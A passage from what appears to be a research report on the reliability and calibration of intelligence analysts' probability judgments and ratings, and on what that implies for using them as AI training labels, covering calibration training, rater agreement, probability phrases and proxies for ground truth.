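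This is one small experiment with analysts who averaged only 14 months in the job. It also gave them all four hypotheses, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. That seems reasonable for weighing evidence but not for coming up with hypotheses, which these analysts didn't have to do.

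The earlier tests they review are weaker still. In one with 24 people, ACH reduced bias towards an initial belief only among those with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced people were less biased to start with. When others suggested testing in 2010, Heuer doubted that it was necessary, asking about two of his main claims, "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?"

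### Calibration training

Some training targets confidence directly. Before the survey, Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials read a short explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it.

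That is a good result for two minutes, but the officials would still have done better by always answering 50%. About 91% of the improvement came from their giving less extreme answers. They took the survey right after the explanation, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a longer commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The three-to-four-hour course gave them repeated quizzes with feedback and taught them to check their confidence by imagining a choice of bets. For example, an analyst who says she is 80% sure imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if she is right and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure.

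About a week before the course and a few days after it, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. For true/false questions, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo, they gave their confidence in each answer. For others, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true/false answers. Afterwards, they were better calibrated on the ranges but even more underconfident on the true/false questions. If they had learned to judge their own knowledge better, they should have become more confident on the true/false questions. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made the analysts less confident, whether or not they needed to be.

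In this study, analysts got 80% of the true/false questions right before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also had no untrained group for comparison, so taking the test twice might account for some of the change. Friedman therefore overstates the result when citing the study as showing that training improved analysts' accuracy.

Forecasting tournaments give more reason for optimism about training. Over four years of tournaments, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour, and Friedman notes that the trained forecasters did significantly better. The forecasters weren't a sample of working analysts, though, and the tournaments scored their forecasts.

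Training that teaches a calculation might avoid simply lowering confidence. Mandel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which analysts made better probability judgments after learning to set out a problem as a branching tree of cases. For example, an analyst could imagine 100 suspicious sites, 30 of them depots. If 24 of the depots and 14 of the other sites have double fences, then 24 of the 38 double-fenced sites, or 63%, are depots. The tree makes her account for how common depots are, which ACH doesn't.

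### Blame and political pressure

Blame for past mistakes can also push analysts towards one-sided errors. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call it "accountability ping-pong" when critics blame agencies first for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm. According to the summary of their argument in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), this blame can change which error analysts try hardest to avoid without making their forecasts more accurate in the long run.

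For example, suppose an office examines 100 sites, of which 30 are depots. It correctly reports 18 depots and wrongly reports seven other sites. After a scandal over a missed depot, it starts reporting sites on weaker evidence. It now correctly reports 27 depots but wrongly reports 28 other sites. Under the standard model for such decisions, the analysts are exactly as good at telling depots from other sites as they were before. But labels for the same kind of site would differ before and after the scandal, and a developer might think the analysts had learned something new.

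Mandel and Tetlock make a similar argument about the training that agencies introduced in response to failures. It warns analysts about overconfidence but hardly mentions underconfidence, so they worry that analysts will hedge everything. This was a hypothesis in 2018, and Kelly and Mandel's results now support it, at least for one course. The evidence that pressure has the same effect on real reports is indirect: the Canadian analysts were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policy.

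An experiment outside the agencies suggests that accountability can help. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. The experiment randomly assigned some of them to be accountable for following a good process, for getting the right answer, or for both. These forecasters did better than those who were not accountable, and accountability for results improved accuracy. The tournament scored many forecasts, whereas critics of an intelligence agency usually pick out one famous failure. According to the National Research Council, working analysts also often have to answer more for following procedures than for being accurate.

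Politicisation, in which analysts slant a judgment towards what political leaders want to hear, is harder to measure. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to use measures of accuracy that are transparent enough to convince rival political camps that nobody has slanted the estimates. Their proposal is meant to earn trust and doesn't show how often slanting happens. Friedman's survey could not detect slanting either, because the answers weren't going to political leaders.

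Average scores can also hide politicisation. The Canadian analysts' mean forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that occurred, so they did not generally overestimate the chance that events would happen. But if they had exaggerated the threat from one country and played down the threat from another, the two errors could have cancelled out. Finding such bias would require enough resolved forecasts to check each politically sensitive subject separately.

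### Why reports look timid and survey answers look overconfident

The Canadian forecasts were underconfident, but Friedman's officials were very overconfident. Kelly and Mandel's study helps explain the difference, because the same analysts made both errors. The table shows their results before the course.

| | Canadian reports | Friedman's survey | Kelly and Mandel: true/false | Kelly and Mandel: ranges |
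|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 analysts | 1,894 officials, mostly military | 70 analysts | the same 70 analysts |
| Task | forecasts in the office's region | mostly facts on many subjects | which city is larger | size of one city |
| Effort | researched report | quick survey | quick survey | quick survey |
| Review | manager, often colleagues | none | none | none |
| Who chose the questions | the office | the researcher | the researchers | the researchers |
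| Result | underconfident | overconfident | underconfident | overconfident |

Neither the type of question nor unfamiliarity with numbers explains the difference. The Canadians were predicting the future while the officials were mostly judging present facts, but Friedman also collected 2,546 forecasts and found even more overconfidence in them. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

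The difference between analysts and other officials is probably not the main cause either. Friedman found overconfidence at each of the four colleges, including the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School, and Kelly and Mandel found it in working analysts who gave ranges. Military and civilian officials did about equally badly.

Review by managers can't fully explain analysts' underconfidence, because the analysts who answered true/false questions were underconfident even though nobody reviewed their answers. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence in their experiment because the usual pressures were absent.

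The difficulty of the questions explains more. Suppose an analyst's confidence averages 75% on any true/false test she takes. She is underconfident if she gets 85% of the answers right on an easy test, and overconfident if she gets 60% right on a hard one. Kelly and Mandel's analysts got 80% of the true/false questions right, while Friedman's officials were right little more than half the time even about statements they rated 90% likely.

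Who chooses the questions affects how hard they are. The Canadian analysts wrote about a region they followed professionally, and they could avoid giving a definite answer to questions they found too hard. About 16% of their forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Friedman's officials had to give an answer on every subject in the survey, though they could answer 50%. The Canadians also had time to gather evidence, which would make them more accurate, but their confidence may not have risen to match.

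Difficulty doesn't explain everything, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts than easier ones. Mandel and Barnes suggested that analysts are cautious when their work is under review, which would explain this.

The most likely explanation is that the questions and the form of the answer largely determine whether people look overconfident or underconfident, and that office review makes their answers more cautious. This is an inference from studies that differ in many ways at once. To separate the effects of effort and review from those of difficulty, researchers would need to have the same analysts answer the same questions both quickly and in reviewed reports.

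### Corrections that don't transfer

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat its chances as closer to 60% than 90%, and to adjust other people's advice in the same way. This would have improved the survey answers but made the Canadian forecasts less accurate, because they were already too cautious. The formula that Mandel and Barnes fitted to those forecasts turns 90% into about 99%.

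The table below shows the expected Brier score for a 90% label from each setting, with and without each correction. It assumes that Canadian events given 90% happened 99% of the time, as the formula implies. The survey correction replaces 90% with 57%, the share of those statements that were true.

| Source of the 90% label | No correction | Canadian correction (to 99%) | Survey correction (to 57%) |
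|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian reports | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.186 |
| Friedman's survey | 0.354 | 0.422 | 0.245 |

Each correction improves the labels it was made for and makes the others worse. Applying the survey correction to the Canadian labels raises error the most, multiplying their expected squared error by about ten.

No single exponent in the Canadian formula would fully correct the survey answers, because turning 90% into 57% takes an exponent of about 0.13, while turning 10% into 32% takes one of about 0.34. The officials were overconfident and also leaned towards yes, so their high answers need a bigger correction. A full correction would need one setting to reduce the confidence and another to shift all the answers down.

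### Biases to expect in labels

Nobody has measured these biases in analysts who were labelling training data, so their likely effect on labels is an inference. Quick labelling is more like the surveys than like report-writing. An analyst who clicks through hundreds of unfamiliar sites will probably be overconfident about the hard ones and lean towards yes if the form names only one possibility. If the form asks for a range, such as how many missiles a site could hold, hers will probably be too narrow. On easy sites in a region she knows well, she may be underconfident.

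Probabilities from reviewed reports are more likely to be too cautious, especially on the subjects that matter most to policymakers. They may also reflect any political pressure, or the last failure that got an agency into trouble. During review, colleagues may catch a careless tendency to answer yes, but review could also make a bias more uniform if everyone in the office is afraid of the same mistake.

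If a developer mixed the two kinds of label, 90% would mean different things in the same training set. To correct them separately, the developer would need a record of how each probability was produced, including whether anyone reviewed it and whether the form named one possibility or several. The record should also show when analysts took calibration training. A course halfway through a labelling project could make every later label less confident, and a correction fitted to the earlier labels would be wrong for the later ones.

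## How far do analysts agree with one another?

Applying one correction for overconfidence to a group of analysts assumes that they make roughly the same error. If they differ widely, the label on a case depends on who supplied it. The most detailed figures on how people differ when they grade intelligence reports come from a University of Melbourne experiment published in 2019, but none of its raters was an intelligence analyst and all the problems were hypothetical.

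The 15 raters were humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays. Each scored the same 64 reports over four working days. The reports answered four invented problems, which came with all the information needed to solve them. The report writers included junior analysts from an intelligence organisation, members of the research team and people who had responded to Facebook advertisements.

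The raters used the rubric that ODNI's evaluators use to grade real reports, except for the standard on consistency with earlier judgments, because the invented problems had none. They first spent two hours scoring practice reports and settling their disagreements. Even so, the ICC for a single rater's total score was only 0.366, which means differences between the reports accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores and the raters accounted for the rest. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or above is excellent. Averaging the raters' scores raised the ICC to 0.608 for three raters, 0.768 for six and 0.897 for all fifteen.

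The rubric caused some of the disagreement. Raters agreed least about the standard on images, maps and charts, and dropping it raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. In a discussion afterwards, one rater "often had trouble distinguishing between fair and good". Another complained that a report could earn a "fair" for an unexplained probability but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. Some felt that the rubric rewarded reports for putting facts and assumptions under separate headings, even when they were sorted badly. A model trained on such marks could learn to add the headings without separating facts from assumptions correctly.

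### Why averages are more reliable

Suppose that each score has two parts: the report's own level, which is what raters would give it on average, and one rater's departure from that level. Call the variance of the levels *T* and the variance of the departures *E*. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variation that comes from the reports:

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

Averaging *k* raters leaves the report's level unchanged. If the raters' departures are independent, it also divides their variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *T* / (*T* + *E*/*k*). Setting the total variance to 1 makes *T* equal to *r* and *E* equal to 1 − *r*, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

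reliability of the average = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The table compares its predictions with the Melbourne results.

| Raters | Predicted from 0.366 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the figures for one rater and for fifteen come from the same estimated variances and so have to fit the formula. For the smaller groups, the researchers averaged the ICC over every possible group of each size. Those means are slightly lower than the formula predicts, probably because its curve flattens as *r* rises, so groups with unusually low agreement lower the mean more than groups with unusually high agreement raise it.

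The formula is more useful for planning. A developer who wanted a reliability of 0.90 from raters like these would need 16 of them for every report, which is impossible if only three cleared analysts are qualified to judge the question.

The ICC also depends on how much the reports differ, so figures from separate studies are hard to compare. Suppose raters' scores depart from each report's level with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the reports' levels also have a standard deviation of 10, the ICC is 100/200, or 0.50. If the reports are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, the ICC falls to 25/125, or 0.20, although the raters are no less careful. The Melbourne reports varied a good deal. Other users of the writing platform scored 40 of them on a 100-point scale, and their average scores ranged from 10 to 85.

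### What practice adds

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, members of the same group, had earlier tested whether practice improves agreement. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, they gave 27 reports to 41 postgraduate students in London. Three students scored each report after about half an hour with the rubric, and the ICC for their average was 0.294. Another 36 students worked in twos and threes for 45 minutes to agree on marks for a practice report, then individually scored 13 of the original reports. For the ten reports that had three raters, the ICC for the average rose to 0.612. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that corresponds to about 0.34 for a single rater, close to the 0.366 in Melbourne.

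The size of the improvement is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.612 ran from −0.10 to 0.89. Marcoci and colleagues had also picked those 13 reports because the first students disagreed about them most, so some improvement was likely by chance. Students who practised together later scored the same report, and they may have agreed because they had settled on an interpretation of the rubric that other groups would not have shared.

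ODNI's procedure could have the same weakness. Two evaluators review a report and discuss their marks, and a third checks the result. The discussion should produce agreement within the team, so ODNI would have to send the same report to two separate teams to learn whether the marks are reliable.

Agreement also depended on how the marks were combined into an overall score. When the researchers stopped simply adding up the marks and instead required a report to reach a minimum on every standard to earn each grade, the ICC in the first experiment fell from 0.294 to zero. Under that system, a dispute about one standard can change the whole grade. Practice also did little to improve agreement on some of the most important standards, and the students still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the quality of the logic.

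### What "likely" means to different analysts

Analysts can believe they agree when they don't. One analyst wrote that a ceasefire "is holding but could be broken within a week", and later explained that he meant about a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped him prepare the article thought the chance was about 80%. Neither noticed the difference until someone asked for numbers.

Two studies asked analysts how they interpret phrases that express probability. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked 34 Canadian and 27 British analysts how well each percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart of people who might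 belong to an insurgent group. The chart described each person's link to the group with a phrase such as "highly likely", and the participants gave the probability they thought the phrase meant.

The table shows the average best-fitting number in the Canadian and British samples and the median answer in the Dutch one, next to the range in ODNI's directive.

| Phrase | US official range | Canadian mean | British mean | Dutch median |
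|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 23% | 17% | 30% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% | 74% | 70% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 84% | 89% | 95% |

The typical answers are similar in the three countries, and in the middle of the scale they fall within the official ranges. Individual analysts differ far more. The standard deviation for "likely" was 25 points among the Canadians and 20 among the British. The Dutch answers for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%, and across all eight phrases the gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged 64 points. That gap overstates how much analysts usually disagree, because it depends only on the two most extreme answers for each phrase.

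Some extreme answers were probably mistakes. The British average for "remote chance" was 17% with a standard deviation of 31.5 points, so at least one analyst must have chosen a number above 70%. An answer that high looks more like a misunderstanding of the task than an opinion about the phrase.

Official definitions often didn't match how the analysts read probability words. Only 56% of the British analysts' readings fell within the ranges set by Britain's Defence Intelligence organisation, and 53% fell within the American ranges. Ranges that Ho and colleagues built from the Canadian analysts' answers contained 79%. The American scale may have scored poorly partly because the answer sheet offered 0% and 10% but nothing between 1% and 5%. The new ranges were also wider at the extremes, so readings were more likely to fall within them.

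Analysts also choose different words for the same number. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, showed 26 British analysts 11 spinners with different shares of black and asked them to describe in words the chance of landing on black. They used 145 distinct phrases. They used "possible" for chances from 10% to 60%, and nobody used "realistic possibility", the phrase Defence Intelligence prescribed for 25–50%.

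Individuals seem fairly consistent in their own answers. When a phrase appeared twice in the Dutch chart, participants gave the same number 84% of the time, and the two answers differed by an average of three points. Both instances were on the same page, so people may have remembered or copied their first answer. Dhami describes an earlier study of 119 CIA analysts, in which each analyst's own answers also varied much less than the answers of different analysts. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* finds the same pattern in other groups, but notes that some researchers dispute it because context can change what a person takes a phrase to mean.

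If one analyst always uses "likely" to mean 60% and another always uses it to mean 80%, a developer could ask each of them once what the word means and use the answers to translate their old reports. This doesn't work for an analyst whose meaning changes from day to day. For new labels, it is simpler to ask for the number. Numbers also help readers. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people recruited online, whose interpretations were closer to NATO's official meanings when an assessment gave numerical ranges, with or without the probability words.

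### Grades for sources

The same vagueness may affect the grades that analysts and collectors give to raw reports. Under NATO's system, often called the Admiralty code, they rate the source's reliability from A to E and the information's credibility from 1 to 5, using F or 6 when they can't judge. A report graded B2 is "probably true" and comes from a "usually reliable" source.

Most of these grades are defined in words, so they may be less ready to use as training labels than they look. Credibility grade 3 means "possibly true". If analysts use that phrase as loosely as the British analysts used "possible", a 3 could mean anything from a 10% to a 60% chance that the information is true. Grade 1 means other sources have confirmed the information, so two analysts could give different grades because only one of them has seen the confirming report. Both points are inferences from the definitions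 and from the research on probability words. To measure agreement on the grades, researchers would have to give several analysts the same raw reports and background files.

### When experts hold different standards

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, even after training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after practising with the scales and discussing them for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities for a single psychiatrist. With all eight qualities pooled, it was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula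 predicts.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, individual ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for those about self-harm, and 0.46 for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is modest, and responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide.

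The ICC was lowest for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C said a response deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

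The researchers conclude that such disagreements are principled, so more training won't remove them, and that an average of the three scores represents nobody's view. The point about averaging is convincing for this quality, because a response that A scores 4 and C scores 2 averages near 3, a mark neither of them thought it deserved. The point about training is only partly convincing, because Rater C was applying a simple rule that evidently still differed from Rater A's after the practice session. A rubric could ask separately whether the response mentions that it comes from an AI, and the psychiatrists would surely agree about that. Someone would still have to decide how much it matters, since the psychiatrists might disagree.

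These results come from psychiatrists judging advice, which often has no correct answer that anyone can look up. They are probably a better guide to how analysts would differ over the quality of a draft, or over which of two warnings is more useful, than to how they would differ over questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a site holds missiles.

### Four causes of disagreement

Two analysts may label the site in the valley differently for any of four reasons, and a developer would want to respond differently to each.

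Two analysts may disagree because one of them was careless. A tired analyst might click "depot" when she meant "ammunition store", for example. The developer can check for this by giving her some of the same cases again a few weeks later, with new file numbers so that she doesn't recognise them. If her first and second answers differ about as often as her answers differ from her colleague's, carelessness or some other inconsistency within each person could explain the disagreement. Neither the Melbourne raters nor the psychiatrists scored anything twice, so nobody can say how much of their disagreement came from such inconsistency.

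Alternatively, the analysts may have different information. For example, only one may have read a report that a missile brigade recently bought heavy cranes. Researchers can test this by recording what each analyst has read, then giving both the same file and asking again. If their answers converge, the missing report caused the disagreement. Different information couldn't have caused the disagreement in Melbourne, where every rater had the same self-contained text. Real analysts often have different information, so a panel of them could disagree more than the students did. Some information can't be put in a file, such as what an analyst remembers from twenty years of looking at depots.

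The analysts may also have read the question differently. Asked whether the site is a missile depot, one says yes because it was built for missiles, and the other says no because the missiles left last spring. The developer can ask each analyst to restate the question, or ask a narrower one, such as whether any missiles are there today. If changing the wording ends the disagreement while the evidence stays the same, the original wording caused it.

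Finally, they may have different thresholds or values. Suppose both analysts think there is a 40% chance that the site is a depot, and the form only allows yes or no. If *p* is the probability of a depot, answering yes has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and answering no has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. It is therefore better to answer yes when

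*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Two analysts can agree completely about the evidence and still give different labels. If both put the probability of an event between 25% and 50%, an analyst who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad has a threshold of 50% and answers no, while a colleague who thinks a miss is three times as bad has a threshold of 25% and answers yes. A developer can detect this by asking for a probability as well as a label. If the probabilities match but the labels differ, the cause is the threshold. The same analysts might also prefer different drafts of a warning, because one of them cares more about false alarms.

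A labelling study could test all four causes at once. Each analyst would give a probability, a yes or no and a list of the sources they read, and some cases would be disguised repeats. The analysts would then judge the cases again, with randomly chosen cases given a shared file, others a more precise question, and the rest no change. Comparing these groups would show how much each change reduced disagreement. The unchanged cases are needed because people may change their answers just from thinking about a case again. If analysts with the same file and the same precise question still give different probabilities, and do so consistently, they are weighing the evidence differently, perhaps because of their past experience.

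The right remedy depends on why the analysts disagree. More raters or a second look will reduce the effect of carelessness, while misread questions need better wording. Averaging works poorly when analysts apply different thresholds, because the result depends on which values the panel's members happen to hold. When analysts have different information, the minority answer may come from the only person who has seen the crucial report.

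### Agreement without accuracy

None of these reliability figures measures whether the raters were right. In the London experiments, practice also raised the correlation between the students' scores and those of a more experienced group from 0.29 to 0.61. But the experienced raters were members of the research project that had built the writing platform, so the correlation measures agreement with another panel of people. It doesn't measure whether reports that score well on the tradecraft standards are more accurate.

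Suppose an analyst's probability for a case equals the probability that the evidence warrants, plus an error. Over many cases, the errors have a mean of *b*, which is the bias that all the analysts share, and a standard deviation of *s*. The errors that two analysts make on the same case have a correlation of *ρ*, because they trained together or rely on the same misleading source. The variance of the average error of *k* analysts is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

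(*ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρs*²) / *k*² = *ρs*² + (1 − *ρ*)*s*²/*k*

Adding the square of the bias gives the mean squared error of the average:

*b*² + *ρs*² + (1 − *ρ*)*s*²/*k*

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. If *b* = 0.10, *s* = 0.20 and *ρ* = 0.3 (illustrative values, not measurements of analysts), the error is 0.050 for one analyst and 0.031 for the average of three. It cannot fall below 0.022 however many analysts take part. With 15 analysts it would be 0.024, almost all of it shared.

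Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable. If every analyst mistakes the same decoy for a launcher, their scores for that site rise together, and the ICC counts the rise as a real difference between sites. In the table, each analyst is as accurate as before, with a squared error of 0.050, and only the correlation between their errors changes. The table assumes that the warranted probabilities also have a standard deviation of 0.20 and are unrelated to the errors.

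| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | ICC for one analyst | Error of three analysts' average | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.042 |

The panel with the best agreement has the least accurate average. A developer who chose a panel by its ICC would pick this one, and might then hire fewer analysts per case because they seem so reliable. Analysts who work in the same office and read each other's reports are the most likely to have highly correlated errors. Practice sessions could also make errors more correlated if they teach everyone the same mistake, though they may reduce each analyst's individual errors.

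A developer can use disagreement between analysts to calculate part of the error from the labels alone. Half of the average squared difference between two analysts' answers equals (1 − *ρ*)*s*², which is 0.028 in the example with a correlation of 0.3. The other 0.022 consists of bias and shared error, which don't affect the differences between analysts, so the developer can only find it by comparing their answers with something outside the panel.

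## What can stand in for the truth when it is late, disputed or never known?

It is best to compare a panel's answers with what actually happened, but nobody can do that for most of what analysts write. Mandel and Barnes could score only 1,514 of the 3,881 judgments they took from the Canadian reports, or 39%. About a quarter of the judgments explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 plain forecasts. About 16% of those had no usable number because the analyst had written a word like "could", and about 20% of the rest had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. The researchers also dropped 48 that came from teams or had missing data.

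### Why the truth is scarce

An agency can word its forecasts more precisely and record more outcomes, although Mandel notes in Policy Options that careful tracking takes a lot of time.

Other causes are harder to remove. A forecast about the next ten years can't help train a model this year. A conditional forecast has no outcome if the condition never occurs. The owners of the site in the valley are trying to hide what is there, and they may succeed permanently.

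A warning that prevents an attack also leaves a misleading record. Suppose an analyst sees fuel trucks gathering near a border and gives an 80% chance of a raid. The government moves troops there, and the raiders call off the attack. A model trained on that record would learn that fuel trucks near a border are harmless. A developer who knew which warnings had changed events could at least leave those cases out of the training data.

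### The answers that arrive are not a fair sample

Suppose 30 of 100 suspicious sites are missile depots. Over five years, satellites confirm 15 of the depots by photographing missiles there. Proving that a site has no missiles is harder, so only five of the other 70 are ruled out. The developer now has 20 known answers, and 75% of them are "depot". An analyst who gave all 100 sites a 75% chance of being depots would look perfectly calibrated on those 20, and a model trained on them would learn the same overestimate.

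The developer could correct this by counting each confirmed depot twice and each of the five other sites 14 times. But to work out those weights, she would need to know how many of the 100 sites are depots, which is what she is trying to find out.

The Canadian data allow a partial check of whether ambiguous outcomes explain the analysts' good results. Including these outcomes raised the mean Brier score only to 0.090, and in a similar test Mandel and Barnes got 0.097 by treating forecasts without numbers as 50%. These tests are more lenient than they look, because they counted an unknown outcome as 0.5. A 90% forecast then has a squared error of 0.16, but if half of such events really occurred, the average error would be 0.41. Correcting for this adds at most 0.25 to the error in each ambiguous case, which would bring the score for the numerical forecasts to about 0.14. That is still much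 better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so ambiguous outcomes probably don't explain the results. The check doesn't cover the 40% of judgments that were conditional or explanatory, which nobody scored.

### When experience makes a judgment trustworthy

A developer who can't check an analyst's answers might rely on the analyst's experience instead. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when that is reasonable. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how experts go wrong and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a false intuition can feel just like a skilled one.

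Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly. The Canadian forecasts don't fit that low rating. Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, in which the same professional is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others, fits analysts better. They write that analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

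Applying the two conditions to analysts' tasks takes some inference. Identifying vehicles in images meets them best, because a type of truck looks much the same each time and a sharper image can settle a doubtful case. Short-term forecasts about a familiar region can also meet both conditions, if the office records what happened. When an army builds its depots to a standard plan, analysts have regular cues for judging a building's purpose, but they rarely get feedback, and the owner may be faking the cues.

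The US nuclear estimates of the 1960s usually covered the next ten years and were mostly right, so Kahneman and Klein go too far in thinking that long-term political forecasts fail the first condition almost completely.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. An analyst whose warnings prevent attacks has the opposite problem, because her best predictions appear wrong.

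Their conditions concern intuition, so they apply more to an analyst clicking through hundreds of images than to one who spends a month on a report. A developer still needs a way to check the answers of both, and can choose from several proxy standards.

### Test questions with known answers

A developer can mix questions she already knows the answers to with ones she doesn't, and check how well each rater does on the ones she knows. This works well for object labels, because she can include images of vehicles that someone later identified on the ground.

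It takes many questions to measure a person's skill. Suppose one analyst gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and another gets 70%. On a 20-question test, the weaker analyst will match or beat the stronger one about 29% of the time. With 100 questions, this falls to about 6%. In *The forecasting proficiency test*, a participant in an early forecasting tournament estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Developers can use test scores to decide how much weight to give each rater.

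The main weakness is that analysts who do well on the test questions may not do well on the real ones. The Canadian analysts who took calibration training were overconfident on one kind of question about city populations and underconfident on another. The test questions therefore need to resemble the real ones, but few questions with known answers resemble the hardest real ones.

### Declassified and historical cases

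Old files are closer to analysts' real work. A developer could give an analyst the evidence available in 1957 on whether West Germany would seek nuclear weapons, and score her answer against what happened.

She may know the history, though, and an AI model trained on large amounts of text has probably learned it too. The model could get an excellent score without using the file, just by recalling that West Germany never built a bomb. Developers who used such cases for training would be rewarding memory when they meant to reward the weighing of evidence. Training a model directly on known outcomes carries the same risk.

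A developer can test for this by asking the question without the file. If the model does almost as well, its score shows little about how it uses evidence. She can also edit the file so that the evidence points the other way and see whether the answer changes. Replacing the names helps less, because the model may still recognize the case from dates and other details. The safest cases are events that happened after the model's training data ended, but their files are usually still classified.

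Declassified cases are also a selected group, because agencies decide what to release and famous failures attract more attention than routine successes. But old cases have one advantage over every other proxy, because some involve deception that fooled everyone at the time.

### Logical coherence

Some errors are visible in the answers themselves. Suppose an analyst gives the valley site a 60% chance of being a missile depot, 50% of being an ammunition store and 30% of holding a mine's explosives. If the site must be exactly one of these, her probabilities should add up to 100%, but they total 140%.

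A simple correction is to replace her numbers with the closest set that adds up to 100%. Here that means subtracting 13.3 points from each, which gives 46.7%, 36.7% and 16.7%. Her squared error, added up over the three possibilities, then falls by 0.053, whichever possibility is true. The true answer also adds up to 100% (100% for one possibility and zero for the others), so moving to the closest set that does brings her answer nearer to it.

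Mandel and Barnes cite an earlier study in which Karvetski and colleagues applied this kind of correction to small sets of related estimates and improved both calibration and discrimination.

The guarantee fails if the list leaves out the true answer, for example if the site is an empty decoy. An analyst can also be perfectly coherent without knowing anything, by giving each of the three possibilities a probability of one third.

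### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Rewarding analysts for agreeing with their colleagues would punish the one who knows something the others don't. Peer prediction tries to avoid this. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives an example in which people said whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicted how others would answer. Most people wrongly said yes. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no, many of whom probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, and the paper's method is to choose this "surprisingly popular" answer.

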